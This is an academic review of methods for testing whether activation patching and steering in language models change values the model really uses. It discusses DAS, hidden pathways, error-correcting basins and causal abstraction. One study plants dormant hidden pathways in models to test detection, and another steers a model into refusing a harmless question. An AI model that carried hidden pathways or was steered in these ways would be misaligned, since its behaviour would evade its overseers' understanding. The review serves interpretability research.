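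Makelov and colleagues therefore argue from the structure of a transformer. Making the GPT-2 direction look genuine in this way would require mixing numbers inside the feedforward block with numbers in the hidden state that bypass it, and there is good evidence that these parts have different functions. Alternatively, the block may really contain two signals about name order that cancel out, with the patch changing only one of them. They consider this unlikely because their argument implies that such a pair would exist in every feedforward block between two components that communicate, whatever the block has learned. Wu and colleagues regard directions of this type as facts about how the network represents information, and think a good method should find them.

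Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, help explain why DAS finds these directions. They prove that when a state is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the GPT-2 feedforward block, patching the learned direction reduced the margin by 46.7%, while patching the whole block increased it by 8%, so patching the rest would have to increase it by about 55%. A training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects will favour such a direction.

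They tested this in the last hidden state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as changing the whole input. On movie reviews in a small Qwen model, a DAS direction trained in the usual way moved the margin 3.0 times as far as patching the whole state did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to match the whole-state effect, and this held across fourteen models. Patching the whole state is therefore a useful reference for any learned direction. But an excess doesn't prove that a direction is unused, because the hidden-state direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also had a larger effect than its whole-state patch (140.7% compared with 123.6%).

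The two sides would accept different evidence for a genuine mechanism. Makelov and colleagues want a direction that varies with the feature and that later components read. Its effect should survive when the disconnected part is removed, and should agree with what is known about the surrounding components. Wu and colleagues want a high rate of correct flips on examples not used in training, and a direction matched to a step in a proposed algorithm that does more than return an answer. This report's definition of use is closer to the first standard because it concerns what later computation does with ordinary variation. A high flip rate on new examples is good evidence that a direction controls the behaviour, but a dormant route could also produce that result.

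### States that ordinary text never produces

A natural activation is one that arises when an unedited model processes ordinary text. In the small network, the natural states all have the form (x, 0, x). The patch along v produced (0, 1, −1) and the patch to the third number produced (−1, 0, 1), and neither has this form. So leaving the natural range can't be what makes a patch misleading.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, examine when it matters that an edit produces a state unlike the model's natural ones. They first show that this is common. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and therefore outside the disc.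 For nearly any shape of natural region, some combination of this kind falls outside it. They also measured the states produced by three popular methods (mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and a version of DAS). In each case, these states were further from the natural distribution than natural states were from one another.

They call the divergence harmless if it does not affect later computation. For a layer that multiplies the state by a matrix W, a change δ is harmless if W(h + δ) = Wh. The divergence in the state (−1, 0, 1) is harmless because the only unusual thing about the state is that its first number doesn't match its third, and the output does not depend on the first number. They call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural states, or if it causes a change in behaviour that appears only in some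 other context.

Their example of a hidden pathway uses an ordinary difference of means. A small network assigns a state to class A if any of three units is active, and to class B otherwise. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is active when the first two numbers add up to more than the last two, which is not true of any of these four states. The mean of the A states minus the mean of the B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives

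(0, 0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5)

The first two numbers now add up to 1 and the last two to 0.5, so the third unit becomes active and the answer changes to A. The other two units, which detect natural A states, stay off. Adding the same vector to the second B state activates one of those two units instead. This also changes the answer to A, but through a unit the network normally uses rather than a hidden route. The vector is just the difference between two averages of natural states.

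The hidden route can also affect behaviour in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and an input from the surrounding context. Without the edit, this input must be at least 1 to produce C. On the first edited state, anything above 0.75 is enough. With a context value of 0.5, the edit seems to work as intended, but with a value of 0.9 it produces C, which neither the original state nor the intended one would have produced.

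In a talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a" pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway that does it. An edit that works through a hidden route can support the first claim but not the second.

To reduce this divergence, Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the DAS training objective. The term penalises each patched state's distance from the average of natural states that already have the feature values the patch is meant to produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the flip rate. In an artificial task, a version restricted to the relevant directions reduced it from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting directions worked better on classes left out of training. However, the penalty does not distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues say that reducing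 divergence does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

### How often do edits use hidden routes?

Researchers cannot easily measure how often this happens in real models because they don't know which successful edits used the normal mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The planted units were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an edit that pushed later states past their usual range could activate them. Liu and Chen could then switch the units off to see which flips in the output depended on them.

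The distance between an edited state and the nearest natural states was a poor indicator that an edit had worked through a planted pathway. When the task was to choose "he" or "she", flips through a planted pathway were, on average, closer to natural states than genuine flips were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can trigger a hidden pathway, while genuinely changing a feature often takes a larger one. A penalty on distance at the edited layer could therefore miss flips that use a hidden pathway.

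Their own test repeats the edited run while holding each later-layer neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the margin disappears. The test separated the two kinds of flip well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. A version that checks for unnatural combinations did better on some tasks and no better than chance on others.

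Training directions with DAS made the problem worse. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the flips from newly trained DAS directions depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, and lowered the flip rate only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen also prevented DAS from using the directions that carried the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining flips on this task still went through the planted pathways.

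In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of the flips from standard edits depended on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when DAS was barred from both the direction it would normally have found and the main direction of natural variation. On a grammar task, 49 of its 154 flips then seemed to depend on neurons pushed out of range. Standard edits in these models evidently don't often force single neurons to extremes. The 0.8% figure is only weak evidence against unnatural combinations of neuron values, because the same test caught at most 2.6% of the planted pathways of that type.

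### Layers that pull a state back

So far the edited state has stayed where the researcher put it, but in a deep model, later layers may move it. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that layers draw disturbed states back toward regions that produce coherent text. They call these regions basins, by analogy with a valley where water from any point collects at the bottom.

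To map the basins, they take a natural state and draw a circle through it, centred on the origin, so that every point on the circle is a vector of the same length. They pass all the points through one or more layers and take two measurements:

- Norm growth is the length of the output vector divided by the length of the input vector.
- Speed is how far the output moves for a small step around the circle. Low speed means that the layers bring neighbouring states closer together relative to the states around them, which is the sign of a basin. High speed means that they spread states apart.

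In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, natural states lay in regions of low speed and moderate norm growth, and a barrier of high speed usually separated two natural states. The researchers also made synthetic states with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. Pairs of synthetic states generally shared one basin. At many layers, synthetic states shrank where natural states grew, and at the best layers this difference alone was enough to distinguish the two types almost perfectly.

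Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic states into Llama and followed them through later layers, where the growth of their norms gradually approached the natural rate. They interpret this as error correction. The evidence is indirect because a state can grow at a natural rate without carrying natural content, and the measurement does not show that a corrected state returns to the meaning it had before the disturbance. Some of the experiments also removed almost all the preceding text to isolate the feedforward blocks.

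On this account, steering moves a state over a barrier into another basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, states from refusals and from ordinary answers lay in different basins along the refusal direction. The researchers asked "Why is the sky blue?" and steered only the first token of the response, just far enough to reach the refusal basin. The model refused, and the states at later tokens lay in the refusal basin without further steering. This may be simply because the model was continuing a text that already began with a refusal.

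In a more quantitative test, the researchers steered English text toward Chinese and compared the best fixed strength with a strength chosen for each token to move the state to the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On text from the source used for tuning, the share of Chinese tokens was 68.1% with the fixed strength and 69.1% with the per-token strength. On text from another source, the shares were 74.8% and 77.9%, and the best possible choice of strength for each token would have given 82.4%. These gains are modest, but they suggest that the basins help predict what the model will do.

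### Why a large effect and no effect can both mislead

Adding a little of v to the penguin state may hardly move the margin, even if v represents "the true answer is yes" and later layers use it. If the state stays in its original basin, later layers compress the difference, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use v. The model may well respond to the same difference when it arises naturally, because other parts of the state then change with it and may carry the state over the barrier. A null result is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use v if the edited difference is still present several layers later and the answer doesn't change.

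Now suppose the researcher doubles the strength and the answer flips. When the state is near a barrier, a small increase in strength can have a large effect, and the size of that effect reflects the difference between two basins. The flip therefore does not prove that the model relies heavily on ordinary differences along v. The push may also have activated a unit that no natural state activates. This risk grows when the steering vector is many times larger than the natural change it imitates. If later layers then return the state to a natural region, inspecting those layers could reveal nothing unusual, even though the state got there by an unnatural route.

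Testing several strengths helps with both problems, particularly if one of them equals the size of the difference between matched natural states. An effect that appears at that size and grows steadily is easier to attribute to normal processing than one that appears suddenly at five times that size. Such an effect still isn't conclusive, because the patch along v in the small network would have shown the same pattern. It used only the natural difference between two runs, and the output would have risen linearly as the researcher applied more of it.

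## How can one test whether later computation reads the edited value?

If an edit changes a value that a model uses later, the result should depend on both the new value and what the model does with it. Suppose someone changes the running total in a calculation from 10 to 20. If the next step is to add 3, the result should be 23, and if the next step is to double the total, it should be 40. If the person had overwritten the final answer instead, it would be the same number whatever the next step was.

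A researcher could apply this test to the penguin vector by asking the model to answer A for yes and B for no, then repeating the question with the letters' meanings swapped. If v represents "the true answer is yes", adding it should favour A before the swap and B after it. If v only raises the probability of certain words, the swap should not change which letter it favours.

### A task with a known next step

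Shih and colleagues ran this kind of test on their state-tracking task, in which each prompt lists a short sequence of moves. In one version, the states are the quaternions 1, i, j and k and their negatives, and each move multiplies the current state from the left. Order matters because i × j = k but j × i = −k. Starting from 1, the moves "j, then i" lead to k, and the moves "i, then j" lead to −k. The letter depends only on how often each move occurs, so a model can find it by counting moves. The sign also depends on the order, so the model has to keep track of it. The other version uses the eight symmetries of a square, which also have a part that depends on order. Shih and colleagues call this part the hidden bit.

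They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state after every move, and then edited the hidden state at the token where the text gives the current sign. Suppose the current state is k. The edit leaves the text alone and changes the hidden state at layer 12 to

h + P(mean(−k) − mean(k)),

where mean(k) is the average hidden state at that token when the current state is k, and P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen subspace. The subspace has 16 of the hidden state's 3,584 dimensions, which makes this a rank-16 edit, and it comes from differences between the average states for the two values of the hidden bit. A model that computes from the edited value should apply the next move to −k, although the text still shows k.

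| Next move | Result from the original state, k | Result from the edited state, −k |
|---|---|---|
| i | −j | j |
| j | i | −i |

After the edit, the next sign should be plus if the next move is i and minus if it is j. An edit that merely favoured one sign would give the correct sign for only one of these moves.

On new sequences, the next hidden bit agreed with the edited state 80% of the time in the quaternion task and 91% in the square task. Agreement was about 2% for rank-16 edits in a random subspace or in dimensions outside the chosen subspace. Replacing the whole hidden state worked no better than the rank-16 edit in the chosen subspace. Editing one dimension was enough for the full effect in the quaternion task, and two were enough in the square task.

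Shih and colleagues then checked that the edit supplied a state rather than an answer. In the move-swap control, they kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move. They measured how often the model's answer matched the result of the actual move and subtracted how often it matched the result of the other move, using only cases where the two results differed. The gap was 0.57 in the quaternion task and 0.68 in the square task. If the edit had always produced the same sign, the gap would have been about zero.

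A hidden state taken from another run, the donor run, might carry the sign that came next in that run, and the model could repeat that sign without computing anything. To test for this, Shih and colleagues used a conflicting-continuation control, in which they injected states from donor runs whose next sign was wrong for the current move. The model followed the current move 80% of the time in the quaternion task and 90% in the square task, and followed the donor run's continuation the rest of the time.

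These controls rule out an edit that only pushes the model toward one sign. They don't rule out an edit that reverses whatever sign the model was about to write, because in both groups flipping a state's hidden bit flips the next state's hidden bit whatever the move is, as both rows of the table show. A task with a reset move, after which the old sign no longer mattered, would be a stricter test. But the edit is made at an earlier token, several layers before the model predicts the next sign, so its effect is much more naturally explained by the model reading the changed bit. In the quaternion task, Shih and colleagues traced most of the effect to one attention connection at layer 22, from the edited token to the place where the model predicts the next sign. Blocking it removed 94% of the effect, while blocking a matched connection from the token for the visible part removed almost none.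 In the square task the effect was spread across several connections, and blocking four together removed 69%.

The result also held in a second model, Mistral-7B, with 93% and 94% agreement. It was weaker when the Qwen model wrote its own sequence of states instead of continuing from a correct one. Among the runs that were correct up to the edited token, agreement was 66% in the quaternion task and 90% in the square task.

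The result depended heavily on the training. A probe could also read the current sign perfectly in the original Qwen model, since the sign is the token in the text, but the edit left that model's next answer at chance. The same was true of a model that Shih and colleagues fine-tuned on final answers only. Later computation in these two models clearly didn't use the information that the probe could decode. This is less surprising given that neither model had learned the rule in the quaternion task. The best probe for the next sign reached only 54% in the original model and 52% in the other. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can hold a value that later steps read and update, and that the test can detect it, but not how often this happens in models without such training.

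### Do function vectors write a state?

A function vector is a steering vector meant to make a model perform a task it would otherwise have to learn from examples in the prompt. To build one for translation into Spanish, Shih and colleagues wrote prompts with ten English words, their translations, and a new word to translate. They also wrote shuffled versions that paired the words wrongly, such as "dog" with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". They then copied attention heads' outputs from correct prompts into shuffled ones to find the heads that most improved the answer. The function vector is the combined output of these heads at the last prompt token, averaged over 45 correct prompts.

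They first tried the method on the quaternion task, using head outputs from the task itself. The function vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the 80% of the rank-16 edit. But the two edits changed the hidden state differently, which can't be seen from the answers alone. The function vector changed it by more than twice as much, and at most 13% of that change (measured by squared length) lay in the subspace that holds the hidden bit. Later layers could still have converted this change into a change of the hidden bit, but this comparison doesn't test that.

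Shih and colleagues tested a weaker prediction for translation and verb tense, where the full test isn't possible. If a function vector works by recreating the state that the model naturally reaches on a correct prompt, copying in that natural state should work too. The vector should also work when scaled down to the size of the difference between the model's states on correct and shuffled prompts. For each model, they chose a task, layer and strength at which steering worked well, and ran 64 new shuffled prompts. As a reference, they copied the last token's natural state into every remaining layer, which raised the margin for the right answer by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. The table gives the effect of each edit as a share of that gain.

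| Edit at the last prompt token | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state, one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, working strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the function vector's size | 61% | −10% |
| Function vector for another task, same size | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, same size | 18% | −32% |

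Neither prediction held. The natural state and the function vector at natural size both had almost no effect at the layer where the oversized function vector worked. The oversized vectors were 77 times the natural size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama.

The lower rows compare edits of equal size in different directions. In Llama, only the function vector for the task clearly helped, so the effect depended on the direction of the edit and not just its size. In Qwen, a vector for a different task did slightly better than the right one, which a test of only the intended vector would have missed.

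Shih and colleagues replaced one state at one token, while the hidden states at all the earlier tokens still came from the shuffled examples. The experiment therefore can't exclude the possibility that the natural state failed because later layers could read those examples again and undo the change. The model may well represent the task across several tokens or layers, in which case no single natural state would be enough. The experiment does rule out the simple account in which a function vector works by putting one token into the state it would have had on a correct prompt.

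In one of two further experiments on the large vectors, Shih and colleagues added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. If those layers had turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, its effect should have survived the subtraction. For all 14 vectors they tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. By that depth, unrelated vectors of the same size had also begun to affect the answer.

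The other experiment is similar to reversing the code for the penguin question. Its prompt assigned the correct answer first to one of two arbitrary labels, then to the other. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. If a steering vector represented "the correct answer", it should have favoured whichever label was correct. But in both models, the part of the steering effect that tracked the correct label was negative, so on average it pushed slightly toward the wrong label. Another part favoured the same label regardless of which answer the prompt had assigned to it. These vectors control the answer, but they don't behave like a value that the model carries forward and applies.

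For this comparison, Shih and colleagues used one task and one layer in each model, choosing both because steering was effective there. The comparison therefore concerns how an effective vector works and doesn't estimate how many vectors work this way. The task, layer and strength all differed between the models, so those differences may entirely account for the contrast between Llama and Qwen.

### Interchange interventions

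The state-tracking test is a special case of a more general method, the interchange intervention. A researcher writes down an algorithm that the model might be using, including its intermediate steps. The researcher then replaces the value of one step with its value on another input and works out the algorithm's new output. The corresponding patch in the model should produce the same output. If the outputs match for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the model, a simplified description that remains correct when someone intervenes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for interpretability research.

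Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that shows why this is more demanding than copying an answer. The model receives four items and must say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in being equal or unequal:

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

One possible algorithm checks whether each pair is equal and then whether the two results match. For the input (A, A, B, C), the left pair is equal and the right pair isn't, so the algorithm answers false. Replacing the left result with the one from the donor input (A, B, C, C), whose left pair is unequal, makes both results "unequal", so the algorithm answers true.

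| Run | Left pair equal? | Right pair equal? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (A, A, B, C) | yes | no | false |
| Donor, (A, B, C, C) | no | yes | false |
| Original with the donor's left result | no | no | true |

The correct answer after the patch is true, although both unedited runs answer false. A patch that carried over the donor's finished answer would therefore produce false and fail the test. Like the next move in the quaternion task, the right pair determines what the edited value should lead to.

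The researcher still has to find where the hidden state stores the left result. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Makelov and colleagues used to train single directions, can learn this location. In its general form, DAS trains a rotation matrix R that gives the hidden state h new coordinates, z = Rh. Each patch replaces a fixed number of these coordinates with those from the donor run and rotates the result back. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches on new pairs of inputs that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

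DAS can find directions that flip answers through a dormant route, as in the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. It also trains on the same answers it is tested on, which raises the broader question of how much of the algorithm was already in the model and how much the search added.

### Can a flexible enough mapping fit any algorithm?

Sutter and colleagues prove that the test is uninformative if the mapping is unrestricted. They allow any reversible function φ from hidden states to new coordinates, not just a rotation. Under a few conditions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The most important conditions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, that every possible output can be reached from some state in each layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

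Roughly, if every input leaves a distinct hidden state, a flexible enough mapping φ can identify exactly which inputs are involved in a patch. It can then set the patched state to one for which the network produces the required answer. The patch succeeds because of the mapping, and the network only has to be able to give every answer.

Their experiments suggest that this can happen even in networks that don't meet the condition of solving the task. With rotations, the equality algorithm fitted the early layers of a small trained network well and the third layer poorly, which seems to show where the computation happens. With a flexible φ, it fitted all the layers almost perfectly. In a network with random weights, the flexible φ still reached over 80%.

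They also tried the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues had used with GPT-2. The proposed algorithm tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. Flexible mappings fitted it perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, accuracy on the task began to rise only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible mapping fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. The fit of a linear mapping rose at roughly the same time as the model's performance.

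An obvious response is to allow only linear mappings, which Sutter and colleagues consider reasonable if one has independent grounds to think that the model encodes the feature linearly. But some features apparently aren't linear, and a researcher who needs a more flexible mapping has no principled way to decide how flexible is too flexible. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

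Another response is to test whether the mapping works on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem guarantees only that a suitable mapping φ exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data, and they describe such a mapping as extreme overfitting. When they trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

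Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) centre their reply on generalisation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept the theorem and agree that, in a minimal sense, a network with such a mapping implements the algorithm, because the mapping gives a researcher full control over every "what if" question the algorithm answers. The mapping may still lack explanatory value, because people rarely want to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs and instead want to know what the system will do with inputs they haven't tried.

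Their example is a child who can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces in the equality task. If the child works out "same" or "different" for each pair, the same method should work for arrows pointing up or down, as long as the child can tell them apart. If the child fails, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness represented at most sameness of faces. An algorithm that relies on states that aren't part of how the system works gives no reason to expect the child to succeed with arrows.

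Accuracy on new examples of the same type may not be enough to show what a model uses, even when the edits rely on a linear mapping. *Parasite Features* tested a deliberately absurd algorithm, in which the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural. No competent model of English works this way, but the study found a linear mapping, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, that made Pythia-1B behave as if it did, including on sentences kept out of training.

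One can combine a direction that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects with an unrelated direction that controls the verb. Patching the combined coordinate then turns a difference in gender into a change in the verb. The dormant routes that Makelov and colleagues described work similarly, but here the direction that controls the verb can be one the model uses all the time, so the edited state needn't look unusual.

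A more plausible hypothesis had the same problem. Llama-3.1-8B might add 27 and 64 as people do, by carrying a one from the units to the tens. Rotations couldn't locate such a carry, but the slightly more flexible mapping found a plane at layer 20 where patches changed the tens digit as predicted. However, removing the plane lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. Other components might have compensated for the loss. But within the plane, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions could line up for verb number, a genuine feature controlled by the number of the subject.

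These objections apply less to the rank-16 edit in the quaternion task than to a trained mapping. Shih and colleagues built the edit from averages of natural hidden states and did not train it to produce the right answers, so there was little chance that the search supplied the computation itself.

### Moving a component's state to another prompt

If a component carries a computation that the model can reuse, moving the component's state into a different prompt should move the computation too. Quirke (2026) tested this in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* on attention heads that already had three kinds of evidence supporting them. The clearest case comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that add or subtract clock times.

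| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Necessity: remove the five selected heads | The log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 on other kinds of question |
| Decodability: read the kind of question from the selected heads | 77% to 91% accuracy across the kinds of question tested in Qwen |
| Repair: put back the leading head's own state at the prompt tokens | Undid 82% of the damage |
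| Transfer: copy the leading head's state from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | The addition answer's log-probability rose by 1.21, but a control patch raised it by 1.34 |

Quirke concludes that the patch moved broad context from one prompt to another and not a specific operation. The first three results could suggest that the leading head selects the operation, as could the raw transfer result, in which the addition answer became more likely. But the control patch raised the score at least as much, even though its donor prompt asked for the same operation as the receiving prompt and so had no addition to transfer.

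The same pattern held in Quirke's main comparison, which includes eight heads or sets of heads, across three models, whose removal could be repaired in the original prompt. None transferred its computation cleanly. Some patches had almost no effect, some moved the answer the wrong way, and the rest did no better than their controls.

A failed transfer is stronger evidence if the method could have detected a success. Quirke checked this in two ways. Adding a function vector to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In one of three training runs of a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, an edit overrode the instruction. It raised the rate of the intended answer from 4% to 94%, while the strongest control of equal size reached 33%. The other two runs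 didn't form a state compact enough to test.

Neither check matches the main experiment, which tries to override an explicit instruction in a full-size model by patching attention heads. A model might hold a reusable representation of "add" and still follow the word "minus" when it appears in the prompt. Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and tested heads rather than whole hidden states. The results are good evidence that passing the first three tests in the table doesn't imply passing the fourth, but weak evidence that these models have no transferable representation of the operation.

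A follow-up on whole hidden states supports the same conclusion, with similar limits. In Qwen, Quirke found a direction that clearly separated (a + b) × c from (a − b) × c, and steered along it while the model wrote its answer. In 32 attempts each way, the model never gave the answer for the other operation, so a true success rate above about 11% is unlikely. But steering one of the two ways hardly affected the output, so that half of the test is weaker evidence.

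### Edits by degrees

All the tests so far replace one distinct value with another. But many features come in degrees, and for these the principle predicts that changing the value by different amounts should change the behaviour by corresponding amounts. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) tested this with verb bias. English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they favour one form or the other. People and language models also tend to repeat whichever form they have just encountered, an effect called structural priming.

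Zhou and colleagues took hidden states at the verb after several sentences with the same verb and form, and averaged them into a steering vector. They added this vector at the verb of a new sentence and measured how much the model's preference moved toward the "to" form. They made vectors for 22 verbs and reported results for Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers.

To edit the bias, they fitted a regression that predicts a verb's preference for the "to" form, on a scale from 0 to 1, from its steering vectors. They then changed each vector as little as possible to give the prediction a chosen value. Without edits, vectors from verbs with a stronger preference for the "to" form pushed the new sentence further toward that form. Replacing each preference b with 1 − b reversed this relationship, and setting all the verbs to the same extreme value nearly eliminated it. So the edit's effect depended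 on the value written, across a range of values, and not only on whether the vector had been disturbed. The edits worked even at layer 5, the earliest layer tested.

The results were different for a second quantity, which combines the verb's bias with the form that actually appeared:

e = b − s, where s is 1 for the "to" form and 0 for the other

For a verb with b = 0.8, the "to" form gives e = −0.2, a small surprise, and the other form gives e = 0.8, a large one. Zhou and colleagues earlier found that surprising examples in a prompt prime language models more strongly, as they do people, and a model that adapts this way needs a quantity like e.

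Editing e before layer 15 had no significant effect, even though a linear probe could already read the form of the example sentence there and edits to verb bias already worked. The model evidently needed more layers to combine sentence form and verb bias into a value that affects later computation. Someone who chose where to edit based on a probe that found both at layer 5 would have edited too early.

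From layer 15 onward, editing e shifted the model's preferences in the graded way Zhou and colleagues predicted. But with unedited vectors, surprising examples did not produce stronger priming. The effect was the reverse, as vectors from verbs that favour the "to" form pushed the model harder toward that form. So the model responded to e when the researchers set it, but natural differences in e between vectors didn't produce the behaviour that e was supposed to explain. If a model counts as using e only when ordinary variation in e has the expected effect, the successful edit isn't enough to show use.

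The edit may also succeed for a simpler reason. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, e depends heavily on which form appeared, so editing it is partly equivalent to showing the model the other form. Separating the two explanations would require changing the degree of surprise while keeping the form fixed, then checking whether the preference still moves by the predicted amount.

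## How does pushing answers one way differ from correcting the wrong ones?

An edit can change a value that the model uses in later computation and still make its answers worse. In the quaternion task, Shih and colleagues deliberately wrote wrong signs into the hidden state, and the model then computed wrong results from them. To find out whether an edit improves a model's answers, a researcher has to compare the answers with the correct ones before and after the edit, including on questions the model already got right.

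### Counting both kinds of flip

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how language models decide whether to act. In one test they gave Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, 600 user requests from the When2Call benchmark, each with a list of software tools. For half the requests the right response was to call a tool. For the other half it was to hold back, for instance because the user had left out a necessary detail. The researchers then steered the model toward calling, and their counts fill a four-cell table:

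| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 431 | 23 (broken) |
| Wrong before | 10 (fixed) | 136 |

Steering broke 13 more answers than it fixed, so accuracy fell from 75.7% to 73.5%. In one case it fixed, a customer gave a name and ticket number and asked about a flight, and the steered model looked up the flight. In one case it broke, a user asked for temperature readings from a sensor network without saying for what period, and the steered model made up a period instead of asking.

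To see which way the answers moved, the researcher has to split the flips by the right answer, because the four cells don't show direction. Here 30 of the 33 flips went from holding back to calling, and calling was right in only 9 of those 30. This is a directional effect: the edit moved answers toward one option whether or not it was right. A selective correction would have fixed many answers and broken almost none. A one-way push toward calling can fix missed calls, but not the 90 wrong calls the unedited model was already making.

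A one-way push can look as if it corrects only wrong answers when the test can't show it making right answers wrong. This happens if a researcher tests the edit only on questions the model got wrong, or if the right answer to every test question is yes and the edit pushes toward yes.

Researchers also use "selective" in another sense. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, score an edit on completeness (whether the intended property changes) and selectivity (whether unrelated properties stay the same). In one of their examples, the edit makes a model continue "The key" with "are" instead of "is". If it did this every time and changed nothing else, it would be perfectly selective in their sense, even though it would turn every right answer into a wrong one.

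### Why a fixed vector tends to push one way

For a small edit, steering changes the margin approximately as follows:

new margin ≈ old margin + a·(g · v)

Here g is the gradient of the margin, which lists how much the margin changes per unit change in each entry of the hidden state. The formula becomes less accurate as a grows because the outputs of later layers also change with a. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* treats those outputs as a separate term.

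Suppose g · v is about the same positive number, s, for every question. Steering then adds a·s to every margin, and every question whose original margin was between −a·s and 0 flips from no to yes. The new answer is correct if the right answer is yes, but if the right answer is no, the edit has introduced an error. In the running example, a·s was 6, which raised the margin on the question about penguins' knees from −1 to +5. If the model had correctly answered no to "Do penguins have gills?" with a margin of −4, the same edit would have raised that margin to +2 and changed the answer to yes, which is wrong.

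At the last layer, ignoring normalisation, g · v is the same for all questions with the same two answer tokens because, as Khorasani and colleagues note, g is the difference between two columns of the unembedding matrix. At earlier layers g depends on the prompt, so g · v can vary between questions. However, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* attributes the effect of steering largely to the vector's projection through the unembedding matrix, which is the same for every prompt.

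In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) treat a model's answer as a degree of belief in a concept, measured in log odds. In their theory, examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, while steering shifts the prior log odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt. To test this, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 sample answers in the voice of a persona, such as a narcissist, and varied the steering strength. A formula with four fitted numbers predicted the model's probabilities at strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98. However, they fitted it to averages over many questions, and an average can shift steadily while individual questions shift by very different amounts. The pattern also broke down at large steering strengths.

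Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured each question's margin with and without steering, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes. The same vector's effect varied from question to question, and on some questions it was the opposite of what was intended. Steering was more reliable when the differences within the example pairs used to build the vector pointed in similar directions. A common summary measure, which *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* also uses, is the slope of the average margin against steering strength. This measure hides the variation between questions and doesn't distinguish wrong answers that steering corrected from right answers that it made wrong.

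Uneven shifts count as correction only if they are positive where the model wrongly says no and negative where it wrongly says yes, without flipping answers that are already right. With a fixed v, the sign of the shift can vary only through g, which reflects how later layers respond to v on each prompt.

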